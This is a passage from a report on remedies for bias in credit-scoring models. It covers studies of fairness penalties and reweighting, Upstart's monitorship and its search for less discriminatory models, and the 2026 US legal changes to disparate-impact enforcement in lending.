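The model without ethnicity reproduced most of the planted bias, with the property's state and county and the applicant's finances serving as proxies.

The fairness penalty left the smallest gap, but largely by making everyone's predictions more alike. It identified the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had originally refused, and it refused more non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved than any other method. Averaging predictions or taking the most favourable one left a wider gap but kept the model's ability to rank applicants. Every method had to refuse some applicants wrongly, because Tenev had each model refuse 7.2% of all applicants, the rate in the altered records, while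 lenders had originally refused only 6.5%.

A lender would normally have only the altered records to check its model against. The model that scored best against them used ethnicity and made no correction for bias, with an AUC of 0.798 against 0.770 for averaging. Averaging did slightly better against the original decisions, at 0.785 against 0.780. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so the second difference may be chance, but the first would have led a lender to reject a correction that worked. The AUC is also a poor measure of bias. The model that left out ethnicity had almost the same AUC as averaging, but its refusal rate for Hispanic applicants was nearly 4 percentage points higher.

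In a second test, Tenev reversed the same number of approvals, but in the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic shares. Taking the most favourable prediction over ethnicity left about two-thirds of the reversed Hispanic approvals as refusals. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity did much better. But Tenev already knew that the bias was in the location, whereas a lender would have to work that out before choosing what to average over.

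These results support correcting the training when the labels are past decisions and the lender has a good idea of how the bias got into them. They don't show how a correction affects profit, because the models were trained to copy decisions rather than predict repayment.

### What the remedies cost in profit

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared eight remedies on seven sets of loan records, which ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The protected group was applicants under 25. The researchers trained models on 60% of each dataset and measured profit and fairness on the rest. The table shows the average change from an ordinary model, with a minus sign in the last two columns where the gap narrowed:

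| Remedy | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Ranking fields within groups | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Fairness penalty | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Adversary | −14% | −9% | −3% |
| Fairness constraint in training | −7% | +7% | +21% |
| Favouring one group near the cut-off | −31% | −75% | −75% |
| Equalized-odds cut-offs | −60% | −26% | +11% |
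| Calibrating each group separately | −27% | +85% | +108% |

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that changes to training, and the fairness penalty in particular, offer the best balance between profit and fairness. The penalty reduced profit the least, but it also did little to narrow the approval gap. For each 1% of profit lost, it narrowed the gap by about 2.7%, compared with 2.9% for reweighting and 2.4% for favouring young applicants near the cut-off. The researchers had set the penalty's strength to maximize profit, which probably explains why both its cost and its effect were small.

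Equalized-odds cut-offs did worst, losing the most profit and widening the gap in error rates that they are designed to close. The researchers chose the cut-offs on one set of applicants and tested them on another, and some of the sets were tiny. In the smallest dataset, each set used to choose the cut-offs contained only about 23 people under 25. Cut-offs chosen on so few people may work badly for others, so a lender with few applicants from a group should be wary of this remedy.

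Favouring one group near the cut-off reduced both gaps the most. It could suit a lender that can't retrain a vendor's model, if the law allows it and the lender can afford it. A lender that can retrain would get most of that reduction from reweighting, while losing less profit and without needing to know each new applicant's group.

The paper also finds that, with the best available trade-offs across all remedies and models, a lender could bring the gap in error rates below 0.2 for about 4.9% of profit, while closing it completely would cost more than 35%. A gap of 0.2 is still large, since the groups' error rates would differ by an average of 20 percentage points. (The four-band lender, with its AIR of 0.5, has a gap of 0.33.) The cost estimates are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best models by their results on the test applicants, whereas a lender has to pick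 its model before it sees how new applicants turn out.

The percentages are likely to differ for lenders with different margins. The study assumes that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the sum lent and that a default loses 27.5% on average, so one repaid loan almost makes up for one default. The four-band lender needs four repaid loans to make up for one default, so approving riskier applicants costs it much more. The study's profit measure also subtracts the interest that the lender could have earned from good applicants it refused, so a 23% drop in that measure doesn't mean that cash profit falls by 23%.

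### Testing on later loans

A remedy that works on old records may not work on later applicants. Merrill and colleagues tested this with mortgages. They trained models on loans made from 2010 to 2014 to predict which borrowers would fall 60 days behind within four years, then tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016. They also trained some of the models to make the distribution of scores similar across groups.

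Nationwide, matching the distributions raised the AIR from 0.75 to 0.80 in a simple linear model and from 0.75 to 0.85 in a more flexible one. In Los Angeles, it rose from 0.65 to 0.75 in both models. The AUC didn't change in any of the four comparisons, so matching seems to make the models fairer without making them less accurate. It is encouraging that the improvement appeared in loans made after the training period.

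The results table rounds everything to the nearest 0.05, so an AUC could fall from 0.82 to 0.78 and still appear as 0.80. A drop that large is unlikely, because the text describes fairer models whose accuracy matched to the second decimal place. The reported rise from 0.75 to 0.85 could also be anything between about 0.05 and 0.15.

The researchers also used the 2015–2016 loans to choose the best of 100 settings for each model, so those loans were no longer an independent test. Testing on a third set, such as loans from 2017, would show whether the chosen model keeps its advantage. The data also lacked the borrower's debt-to-income ratio for 59% of loans. An ordinary model with better inputs might be harder to improve without losing accuracy.

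The data included only borrowers who had already passed a lender's checks, so the researchers calculated approval rates by treating the lowest-scoring sixth as refused. The effect on a full pool of applicants could be quite different.

The same study reports fairer prices but overstates the improvement. In the national linear model, the SMD in interest rates fell from 0.30 to 0.20, a drop of 33%. The study reports a 50% drop because it divides by the new figure instead of the old one.

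### When the file is too thin

Retraining hardly narrowed the accuracy gap that Blattner and Nelson found, even when they gave machine-learning models 219 facts from each credit report. They then examined the reports to see why predictions were less accurate for some people.

Credit scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people with a past serious default, which minority applicants were about twice as likely to have. Differences like these accounted for 46% of the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants.

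The other half of the accuracy gap is harder to explain. It was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, so the models had trouble predicting a first default. Blattner and Nelson wondered whether these people had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus. They added payday-loan records to their models, but the gap didn't shrink. Minority borrowers may also have less stable incomes. In that case a fuller credit report might not help much, because the event that causes the default hasn't happened yet.

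In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for both groups raised minority applicants' approval rate by 8 percentage points, from about 35%. Nearly half of the increase came from no longer refusing people who met the lender's standard. For low-income applicants, the disparity in approvals shrank less. The simulation removes the extra noise in the scores by assumption, so it estimates the benefit of better information but doesn't show how to get it. If some of the noise comes from unstable incomes, a lender could achieve only part of the gain.

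In a second simulation, lenders had to decide on credit scores alone, without facts such as the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The disparity in wrongful refusals grew, which suggests that lenders that drop inputs to narrow a gap may widen it.

Better data therefore seems the right remedy to try first when a model is noticeably less accurate for one group, especially if many people in that group have thin credit files. The payday-loan result shows that new data won't always help, so the lender should check that a new source, such as rent payments, improves predictions for that group before relying on it.

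### What extra approvals do to borrowers

More approvals help a group only if enough of the new borrowers can repay. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this using the borrower's later credit score:

expected change = p × (gain from repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss from defaulting)

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the score on average if the borrower's chance of repaying, p, is above 67%. The four-band lender needs a p of at least 80% to break even, so it refuses some people whom a loan would probably help.

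In group B, a loan raises the average score by 35 points in the 90% band and 20 in the 80% band, but lowers it by 10 in the 60% band and 40 in the 40% band. With its single cut-off, the lender raises the average score of all 400 people in group B by 11 points. If it also approves the 60% band, the increase falls to 10 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. If it equalizes approval rates by approving 80% of group B, the average score drops by 2 points, which they call active harm. If it achieves equal opportunity by approving 81% of group B, the average score drops by 2.5 points.

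Liu and colleagues show that either rule can improve a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on how risk is distributed. In a group with many people between 67% and 80%, for example, the extra loans would raise the average score. They suggest that a lender could decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most. For group B, that would mean approving no one new, because the group has nobody between 67% and 80%.

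Extra approvals are more likely to help if the lender has been underestimating how often the group repays. If people in the 60% band actually repaid 75% of the time, a loan would raise their scores by 12.5 points on average. But a lender can also overestimate repayment, as happened with Black borrowers in Coots and colleagues' study, so it should check calibration near its cut-off before assuming that people just below the cut-off repay more often than predicted.

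The deliberately simple model covers one loan per borrower, assumes that a refusal doesn't change the borrower's score, and leaves out what the borrower bought with the money. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on FICO credit scores from 2003, and the results fitted their theory. But they had to assume how much scores change after a repayment or a default, so the simulations show that harm is possible but not how often it occurs.

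### Costs that change in the next round

Borrowers who repay can apply again with better records, so a remedy's cost to the lender may also change over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends Liu and colleagues' model to study when a fairer policy eventually becomes better for the lender too.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises someone's chance of repaying the next one by 10 percentage points, and defaulting lowers it by 10. The four-band lender expects to lose $5 on a first loan to an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying. If she repays, the lender expects to make $45 on her next loan. If she defaults, it refuses her next time and loses nothing more. When the lender makes the first loan, the possible second loan is therefore worth about $36, well above the $5 it expects to lose. The same reasoning doesn't justify lending to an applicant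 with a 60% chance. The lender expects to lose $100 on her first loan, and even if she repays, her chance rises only to 70%, which is still too low for the lender to profit.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested their theory on FICO data for Black and White consumers, with assumed changes in scores. When the lender's costs came only from loans it made, for each policy that gave fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy was at least as good in the second round for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, and better for one of them. The comparison leaves out what the lender lost in the first round. That loss is tiny for applicants just below the break-even point but grows quickly further down, so the result supports a slightly lower cut-off much better than it supports equal approval rates.

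How the lender closes the gap also matters. If it refuses more applicants from the advantaged group, it loses the future business of people who would have repaid. The second-round gain from the disadvantaged group then has to outweigh that loss.

In the second round, the model's accuracy can improve because borrowers are worse off. Defaulting lowers a borrower's score, which makes refusing her more clearly correct and so makes her easier to classify. A lender that judges its model by accuracy could mistake this for a better outcome.

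All of these forecasts depend on how loans change people's finances. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method for estimating this from data instead of assuming it. The lender records what happens to applicants after its existing model's decisions, such as their savings rate two years later, and uses those records to train a new model. A random sample of approvals just below the cut-off would help too, as long as the lender also followed the finances of similar applicants it turned down.

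## Searching for a less discriminatory model: the Upstart monitorship

Most remedies reduce a lender's accuracy or profit to some extent, and someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. In disparate-impact analysis, this question arises at the third step, the search for a workable model with a smaller gap, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Few public documents describe such a search for a lending model in actual use, and the main exception concerns Upstart.

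In December 2020, after the dispute over its quotes for graduates of three colleges, Upstart reached an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. They appointed Relman Colfax as independent monitor. Relman Colfax published four reports, the last in March 2024. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused a central one, about how much accuracy a less discriminatory model may lose.

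Upstart had already replaced its test-score groups of colleges with groups based on graduates' average income. It also labeled colleges "minority-serving" if at least 80% of their students belonged to one racial group, and compared those colleges only with each other. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment doesn't require the applicant's race, but it depends heavily on the 80% cutoff. On the figures in the 2020 comparison, Howard meets the cutoff and New Mexico State does not.

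### When a gap was large enough to review

The monitor looked for alternatives only if a gap was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The second condition meant an AIR below 0.90 for approvals or an SMD above 0.30 for interest rates. It was needed because Upstart has so many applicants that even small gaps can be statistically significant. With 50,000 applicants in each of two groups, the difference between approval rates of 50% and 49% is statistically significant, but the AIR is 0.98, so the monitor would not look for alternatives. The 0.90 cut-off is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb from employment law.

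In early 2021, Upstart's process approved Black applicants and women less often than their comparison groups, but only the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The ratios for Hispanic applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and people aged 62 or over were favourable. A year later, Hispanic applicants also had an adverse ratio, though it was above 0.90. No gap in interest rates reached the cut-off. The public reports don't give the ratios, so readers can't tell how far below 0.90 the one for Black applicants was. Relman Colfax notes that lenders often find a gap of this size for at least one group, and that it triggers a search for a less discriminatory model but doesn't prove a violation.

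### What the proxy test could not detect

The monitor tested separately for close proxies, which would raise a problem of disparate treatment. For sex and age, the test in Relman Colfax's third report (2022) had up to three stages:

1. Train simple models to predict the borrower's group from Upstart's inputs. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who belong to the group with the share of the group that the model flags. For sex, the score rose from 0.649 with informed guessing to 0.748 with all the inputs. For being 62 or over, it rose from 0.062 to 0.557.
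2. Rank the inputs by how much each one reveals. None passed the cut-off for sex, but several did for age, including the year of the applicant's latest degree.
3. Retrain Upstart's model on younger borrowers only and on older borrowers only, with and without those inputs. An input that does nothing except separate old from young would be useless within either group.

Removing the age-related inputs had a small but statistically significant effect in at least one of the two groups, so those inputs were predicting something besides age. Across its reports, the monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age.

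The test could not rule out proxies that the model builds by combining inputs. Two yes-or-no fields could form such a proxy if everyone in group A gave the same answer to both, everyone in group B gave opposite answers, and half of each group said yes to each field. Neither field alone would reveal anything about a person's group, but the two together would identify it. Relman Colfax acknowledges that a machine-learning model can create such combinations internally and that its method doesn't show whether they predict a protected attribute. The result for sex calls for some caution because the inputs together improved the predictions, although no single input stood out. The monitor considered that improvement too small to matter.

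### The search and its conditions

Because the approval gap for Black applicants passed both tests, the monitor searched for alternatives to the existing model, which it called the baseline. It used an optimisation program to try many subsets of the baseline's inputs. It also varied the hyperparameters, which are settings developers fix before training, such as the limit on the model's complexity. It then retrained each candidate and measured its accuracy and gaps.

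An alternative had to meet five conditions:

- Its performance could not be meaningfully worse than the baseline's.
- It had to pass the ordinary checks that lenders run on a new model.
- It could not create a new gap for another protected group that was both statistically significant and above the review cut-offs.
- If another group already had such a gap, the alternative could not make it significantly worse.
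- It could not introduce a different bias against another group, such as much less accurate predictions of its risk.

The improvement also had to be statistically significant, but it didn't have to be large. The monitor knew of no court or agency that had required a minimum improvement at this stage.

Most candidates failed because they were too inaccurate or didn't raise the AIR. The third report concentrates on two that did better:

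| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Funders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Funders' annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models raised the AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. Either model would have increased Upstart's direct revenue, because Upstart earns a fee on each loan, but the banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the expected losses.

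The calculation probably overstates those losses, because it treats the baseline's predictions as correct. If the baseline gives an applicant a 30% chance of default and Model 2 gives her 20%, the calculation assumes a 30% risk when it evaluates Model 2, even if 20% is correct. When the monitor checked loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models had predicted too many defaults, Model 4 by the smallest margin.

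Model 2 was as good as the baseline at identifying defaulters. Upstart's error measure also covers early repayment, which reduces the interest a funder collects, so the extra 4.8 points may have come mostly from errors in predicting early repayment. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer people who repaid, but it missed more defaulters. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, and nobody had yet checked whether Model 2 met the fifth condition. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same procedure to its current model and later updates.

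### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

The first condition caused the dispute. To measure error, Upstart divides its loan records into equal parts called folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been tested on. With five folds, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the average. On a fresh set of similar loans, the baseline's average error would fall within 10 points of its reported value about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95%. The monitor accepted an alternative if its average error was within the 68% range. Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not.

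Upstart instead compares two models fold by fold. These invented results show why the methods can disagree:

| Fold | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 985 | 991 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 1,019 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The baseline's standard error is 10.6 points, so an alternative that is 5 points worse passes the monitor's rule. But the alternative is worse in every fold. The standard error of the difference is only 0.45 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.8 to 6.2 points.

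Upstart has good statistical reasons for its method. Fold 5 contains loans that are hard for both models to predict, but that doesn't show which model predicts better. Comparing the models on the same loans removes that shared difficulty, just as matched pairs remove differences in applicants' finances. The monitor's range also depends on how the tester measures error. With 15 folds, which is closer to Upstart's practice, the monitor put the range at about 5 points instead of 10, though it thought this was probably too narrow because the folds overlap. A lender with noisier measurements would be allowed a larger loss of accuracy, although its investors would be no better able to bear it. Upstart also argued that it is more exposed than a bank because it sells predictions to banks and investors, who are very sensitive to accuracy and can put their money elsewhere.

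Relman Colfax replies that a paired test can prove that a loss of accuracy exists without showing that it matters. With enough data, even a loss of a tenth of a point would be statistically significant. Developers tune the baseline to do well on the chosen measure, so an alternative will often do slightly worse on it. A lender that insists on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart launches its own models knowing that their error could be 10 or 20 points higher than the average, so it can't easily claim that a model expected to perform within that range fails to meet its needs. Upstart also usually ignores gains of less than one point when deciding whether to update a model.

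The legal wording leaves room for both positions. The commentary on the federal credit rule spoke of a need that could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) found that agencies had variously required alternatives in credit to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to serve the same purpose. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the alternatives that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified would each have cost the lender some interest revenue. (The Bureau issued a new rule on April 22, 2026, as Kaplinsky (2026) reports in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, so the monitor was applying an earlier federal standard.)

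The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy measured during development would last. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better than the baseline in two of five subsets.

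The later loans were not a clean test, so this result supports the monitor less strongly than it appears to. The monitor had chosen which inputs to remove by using all of Upstart's data up to early 2021, including the loans on which it then tested the models, a problem called data leakage. Relman Colfax says it isn't clear whether the leak affected the result or in which direction. It could well have helped the alternative model by favoring inputs that suited those loans. The test also covered only one pair of models and one quarter, and used a simplified version of Upstart's model. It suggests that a loss of 9 points may shrink, but doesn't establish that such losses usually do.

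Upstart's method seems the better way to measure the loss, but the monitor is right that a lender also needs to decide how large a loss matters. The baseline's variation from fold to fold doesn't show this. A lender could set a limit in advance, based on the extra defaults or lower returns that it and its funders could accept, and then use the paired comparison to check whether the loss stays below it. The alternative in the table would pass a limit of 10 points and fail a limit of 3. The lender could then judge Model 2's loss as a fall of up to 0.45 percentage points in annual return, which is more meaningful to an investor than 4.8 points of a confidential measure.

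If each lender set its own limit, some would set it at zero. Upstart, the advocacy groups and the monitor all asked regulators for guidance. Regulators had not provided it when Black and colleagues conducted the interviews they published in 2026. One participant complained of having no "concrete, crispy, guidance".

### What Upstart adopted

Upstart agreed to test for disparate impact before every model update, to use the 0.90 cut-off, and to apply the monitor's other conditions for an alternative. It also developed a search method based on adversarial training but, citing operating costs, planned to use it only when the AIR is below 0.80 or the model overpredicts default for a protected group. For other models with an AIR between 0.80 and 0.90, it uses a more traditional search. The monitor recommended using the new method, if it works, whenever the AIR is below 0.90.

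Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, said in the joint announcement that ended the monitorship that the company's measures "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's (Upstart, 2024). The monitor did not verify Upstart's claims about its new approach, so the public record doesn't show whether approvals of Black applicants rose after the monitorship.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, a type of lending scheme federal law allowed for disadvantaged groups. It would have used applicants' neighbourhoods to target certain groups for lower rates. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it but took no view on its merits.

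### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

A search can succeed because many models may be about equally accurate while making different mistakes. Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this model multiplicity. Suppose the four-band lender approves 40 of the 100 applicants who have a 60% chance of repaying. One model, which relies partly on the applicant's college, picks 30 from group A and 10 from group B. Another relies on rent payments and picks 10 from group A and 30 from group B. About 24 of the 40 will repay in either case, so the models are equally accurate, but the AIR is 0.50 with the first and 0.58 with the second.

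In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) take models that add up weighted inputs and look for the weights that minimise the gap, while limiting both refusals of people who would repay and approvals of people who would default. Limiting both errors prevents a fall in wrongful refusals from masking a rise in defaults. They use mixed-integer programming, which handles problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. This method can also prove that no other weights would do better on the records it was given, which trying random candidates cannot do.

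In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) work out which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are possible. In the four-band example, a perfect model would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, for an AIR of 0.75. A model with equal approval rates must make at least 80 mistakes among the 1,000 applicants, so its accuracy can be at most 92%. The lender's present model is right about 75% of the time, far below that limit. Laufer and colleagues find that in most reasonable settings there is some rule with a smaller gap and no loss of accuracy. The lender may still be unable to find it, because the rule might depend on facts missing from the lender's records.

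Searching is also computationally difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard in general, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Trying every subset of just 100 inputs would require more than 10³⁰ models. They argue that this doesn't excuse lenders from searching, since a lender needs a better model, not necessarily the best one. In their experiments, randomly generating alternatives sometimes reduced the gap on new data without reducing performance.

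Those results were on new data, which matters because picking the model with the best score also favors models whose scores are too high by chance. If a lender tests 1,000 models that all have a true AIR of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.02, the best one will appear to have an AIR of about 0.86, and the lender would report an improvement that doesn't exist.

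A court faces a harder version of this problem, because the person suing has usually seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid and everyone in the new records. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and no approval gap on the second, yet it is useless for lending. It would pass any standard based only on measured accuracy and gaps. They conclude that courts must also judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, for instance by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original. This supports the monitor's view that one accuracy figure isn't enough to judge an alternative, but it doesn't support a 10-point allowance in particular.

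### A wider definition of the gap

All these searches try to reduce differences in approvals or prices. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that this overlooks how well a model identifies good borrowers in each group. They imagine a lender that uses an accurate score for one group and flips a coin for the other. If each group has 100 applicants and 50 of them would repay, the lender might approve 50 people in each group and have an AIR of 1. But it approves all 50 good borrowers in the first group and only about 25 in the second. They call this difference in accuracy differential validity, and measure it by comparing approval rates among people who would repay, as the equal opportunity metric does. They base the argument on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's stated purpose of making credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

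An earlier version of their work, *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024), simulates a lender that is considering 81 possible new inputs. Many of them widen the approval gap while narrowing the validity gap. The paper would let regulators set an exchange rate, w, and accept an input if

increase in approval gap ≤ w × decrease in validity gap

Suppose an input widens the approval gap by 0.5 percentage points and narrows the validity gap by 1.2. If w is zero, which is how Caro and colleagues characterise the traditional approach, the input fails. If w is 0.5, it passes, because the 0.5-point widening is less than 0.6, which is w times 1.2. Records of utility bills or payday loans could be inputs of this kind, since they may help predict repayment but also differ by race.

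A lender could score perfectly on Caro and colleagues' chosen measure by approving everyone, including those who will default. The researchers recognise that regulators could also measure loans to people who default. A workable rule would need to include those loans, along with repayment estimates for refused applicants.

The wider definition might have changed the debate over Upstart's use of education data. The company argued that this data helped it assess people with little credit history. Using it could therefore narrow the validity gap, even if it widened the approval gap. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required Upstart to test its model's accuracy for each group and report the results, but they are not public.

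## What the law requires lenders to test and allows them to change

The search for a fairer Upstart model was based on the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, which the federal government has since abandoned. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, under which the Act covers disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Other laws still give many lenders good reason to measure group gaps, but some ways of closing a gap now carry more legal risk.

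### Does the Act cover disparate impact?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex or another protected attribute. The CFPB's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), compares this wording with other civil rights laws. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the results of an action. Employment law, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no such phrase in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

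For almost fifty years, the federal regulation relied instead on the Act's legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB considers that history insufficient without supporting words in the Act. It also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design credit policies, or to avoid cheaper new methods because they can't predict the effect on each group.

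The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued on May 27, 2026. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. The CFPB had already answered that the phrase has no special meaning, since the Court used it interchangeably with "because of" in that case. That answer seems fair. NFHA adds that bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

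Critics have a better argument based on the Fair Housing Act's section on lending, which forbids discrimination in real estate loans because of race and does not mention effects. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*, that this section covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on an older case about a different law that did refer to effects in a neighbouring phrase. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. According to comments the CFPB received, one federal appeals court has held that the Act covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

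Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act and ask a judge to disregard the rule. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That protection alone could defeat a claim about decisions made since July.

The NFHA case may take a long time. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, and the parties have until January 12, 2027 to file their written arguments (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A ruling before then is unlikely, and the losing side will probably appeal. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts (NCLC, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

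Accounts already differ somewhat on how the rule affects testing. BLDS and SolasAI, two of the plaintiffs in the first case, help lenders find and reduce bias, and they allege that they have lost work because lenders have cut back. A commenter on the proposed rule had predicted little change in banks' compliance programs, since banks would still face claims under other laws. The two firms have an interest in the outcome, but they can see directly whether lenders are buying fewer tests.

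### The laws that still apply

The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact suit, though one from the federal government is less likely. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) lists the housing department and the Department of Justice among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees many non-bank lenders, joined them on August 7, 2026. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC also changed the compliance terms of three earlier settlements. The main regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

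The absence of examinations may affect lenders' behaviour more than the change in legal theory does. The people Black and colleagues interviewed had described examinations as a stronger incentive to test than private lawsuits.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (NFHA (2026) welcomed it). New Jersey had adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the trade group's objections:

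- Someone challenging a lender can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants.
- The challenger doesn't have to show that the gap is large or statistically significant.
- In home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

If the association describes the rule correctly, a lender with an AIR of 0.98 might have to defend its model in New Jersey, although Upstart's monitor would not have looked for an alternative. The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. It sued on September 3, 2026, asking the court to strike down the rule on the grounds that it violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and that federal law overrides it.

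| Law | Loans covered | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | The CFPB's rule rejects them; two lawsuits challenge the rule |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 |
| New Jersey's discrimination law | Home loans, among other things | A 2025 state rule allows them; lenders are suing |
| Massachusetts consumer protection law | Consumer loans | The Attorney General used them against Earnest, which settled |

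### The Earnest settlement

Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, while denying that it had broken any law. The state's Attorney General brought the case under its consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. She alleged that Earnest's past use of the college default rate violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and so also violated state law. She also alleged that this use was racially discriminatory and an unfair practice in itself.

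The CFPB's rule undermines the first argument, because the alleged violation was a disparate impact on approvals and loan terms. The second argument doesn't depend on the federal Act in the same way, so a state could still use it. No court has tested either argument against Earnest. The settlement doesn't give approval rates by race, so the size of the alleged gap isn't public.

The Massachusetts Attorney General treated the failure to test as part of the violation. She alleged that Earnest used its models without taking reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination, and that it had not tested them for disparate impact, measured the effect of certain inputs, or checked its human underwriters' decisions. Company policy required written confirmation to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair lending standards, but the officer allegedly never received any.

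Besides annual tests of its models and knockout rules, Earnest must now:

- check the decisions of any human underwriters every year;
- keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, settings, dates of use and test results;
- record each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and price, and any later missed payments or default;
- set up an oversight team to which staff can report concerns about bias without repercussions;
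- report to the state after an initial review, then every year for three years.

A tester with these records could measure most of the group gaps described earlier if Earnest could establish or estimate each applicant's race, which the settlement leaves to Earnest. The settlement also sets no cut-off for the AIR and no limit on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose, so a dispute like the one between Upstart and its monitor could easily arise.

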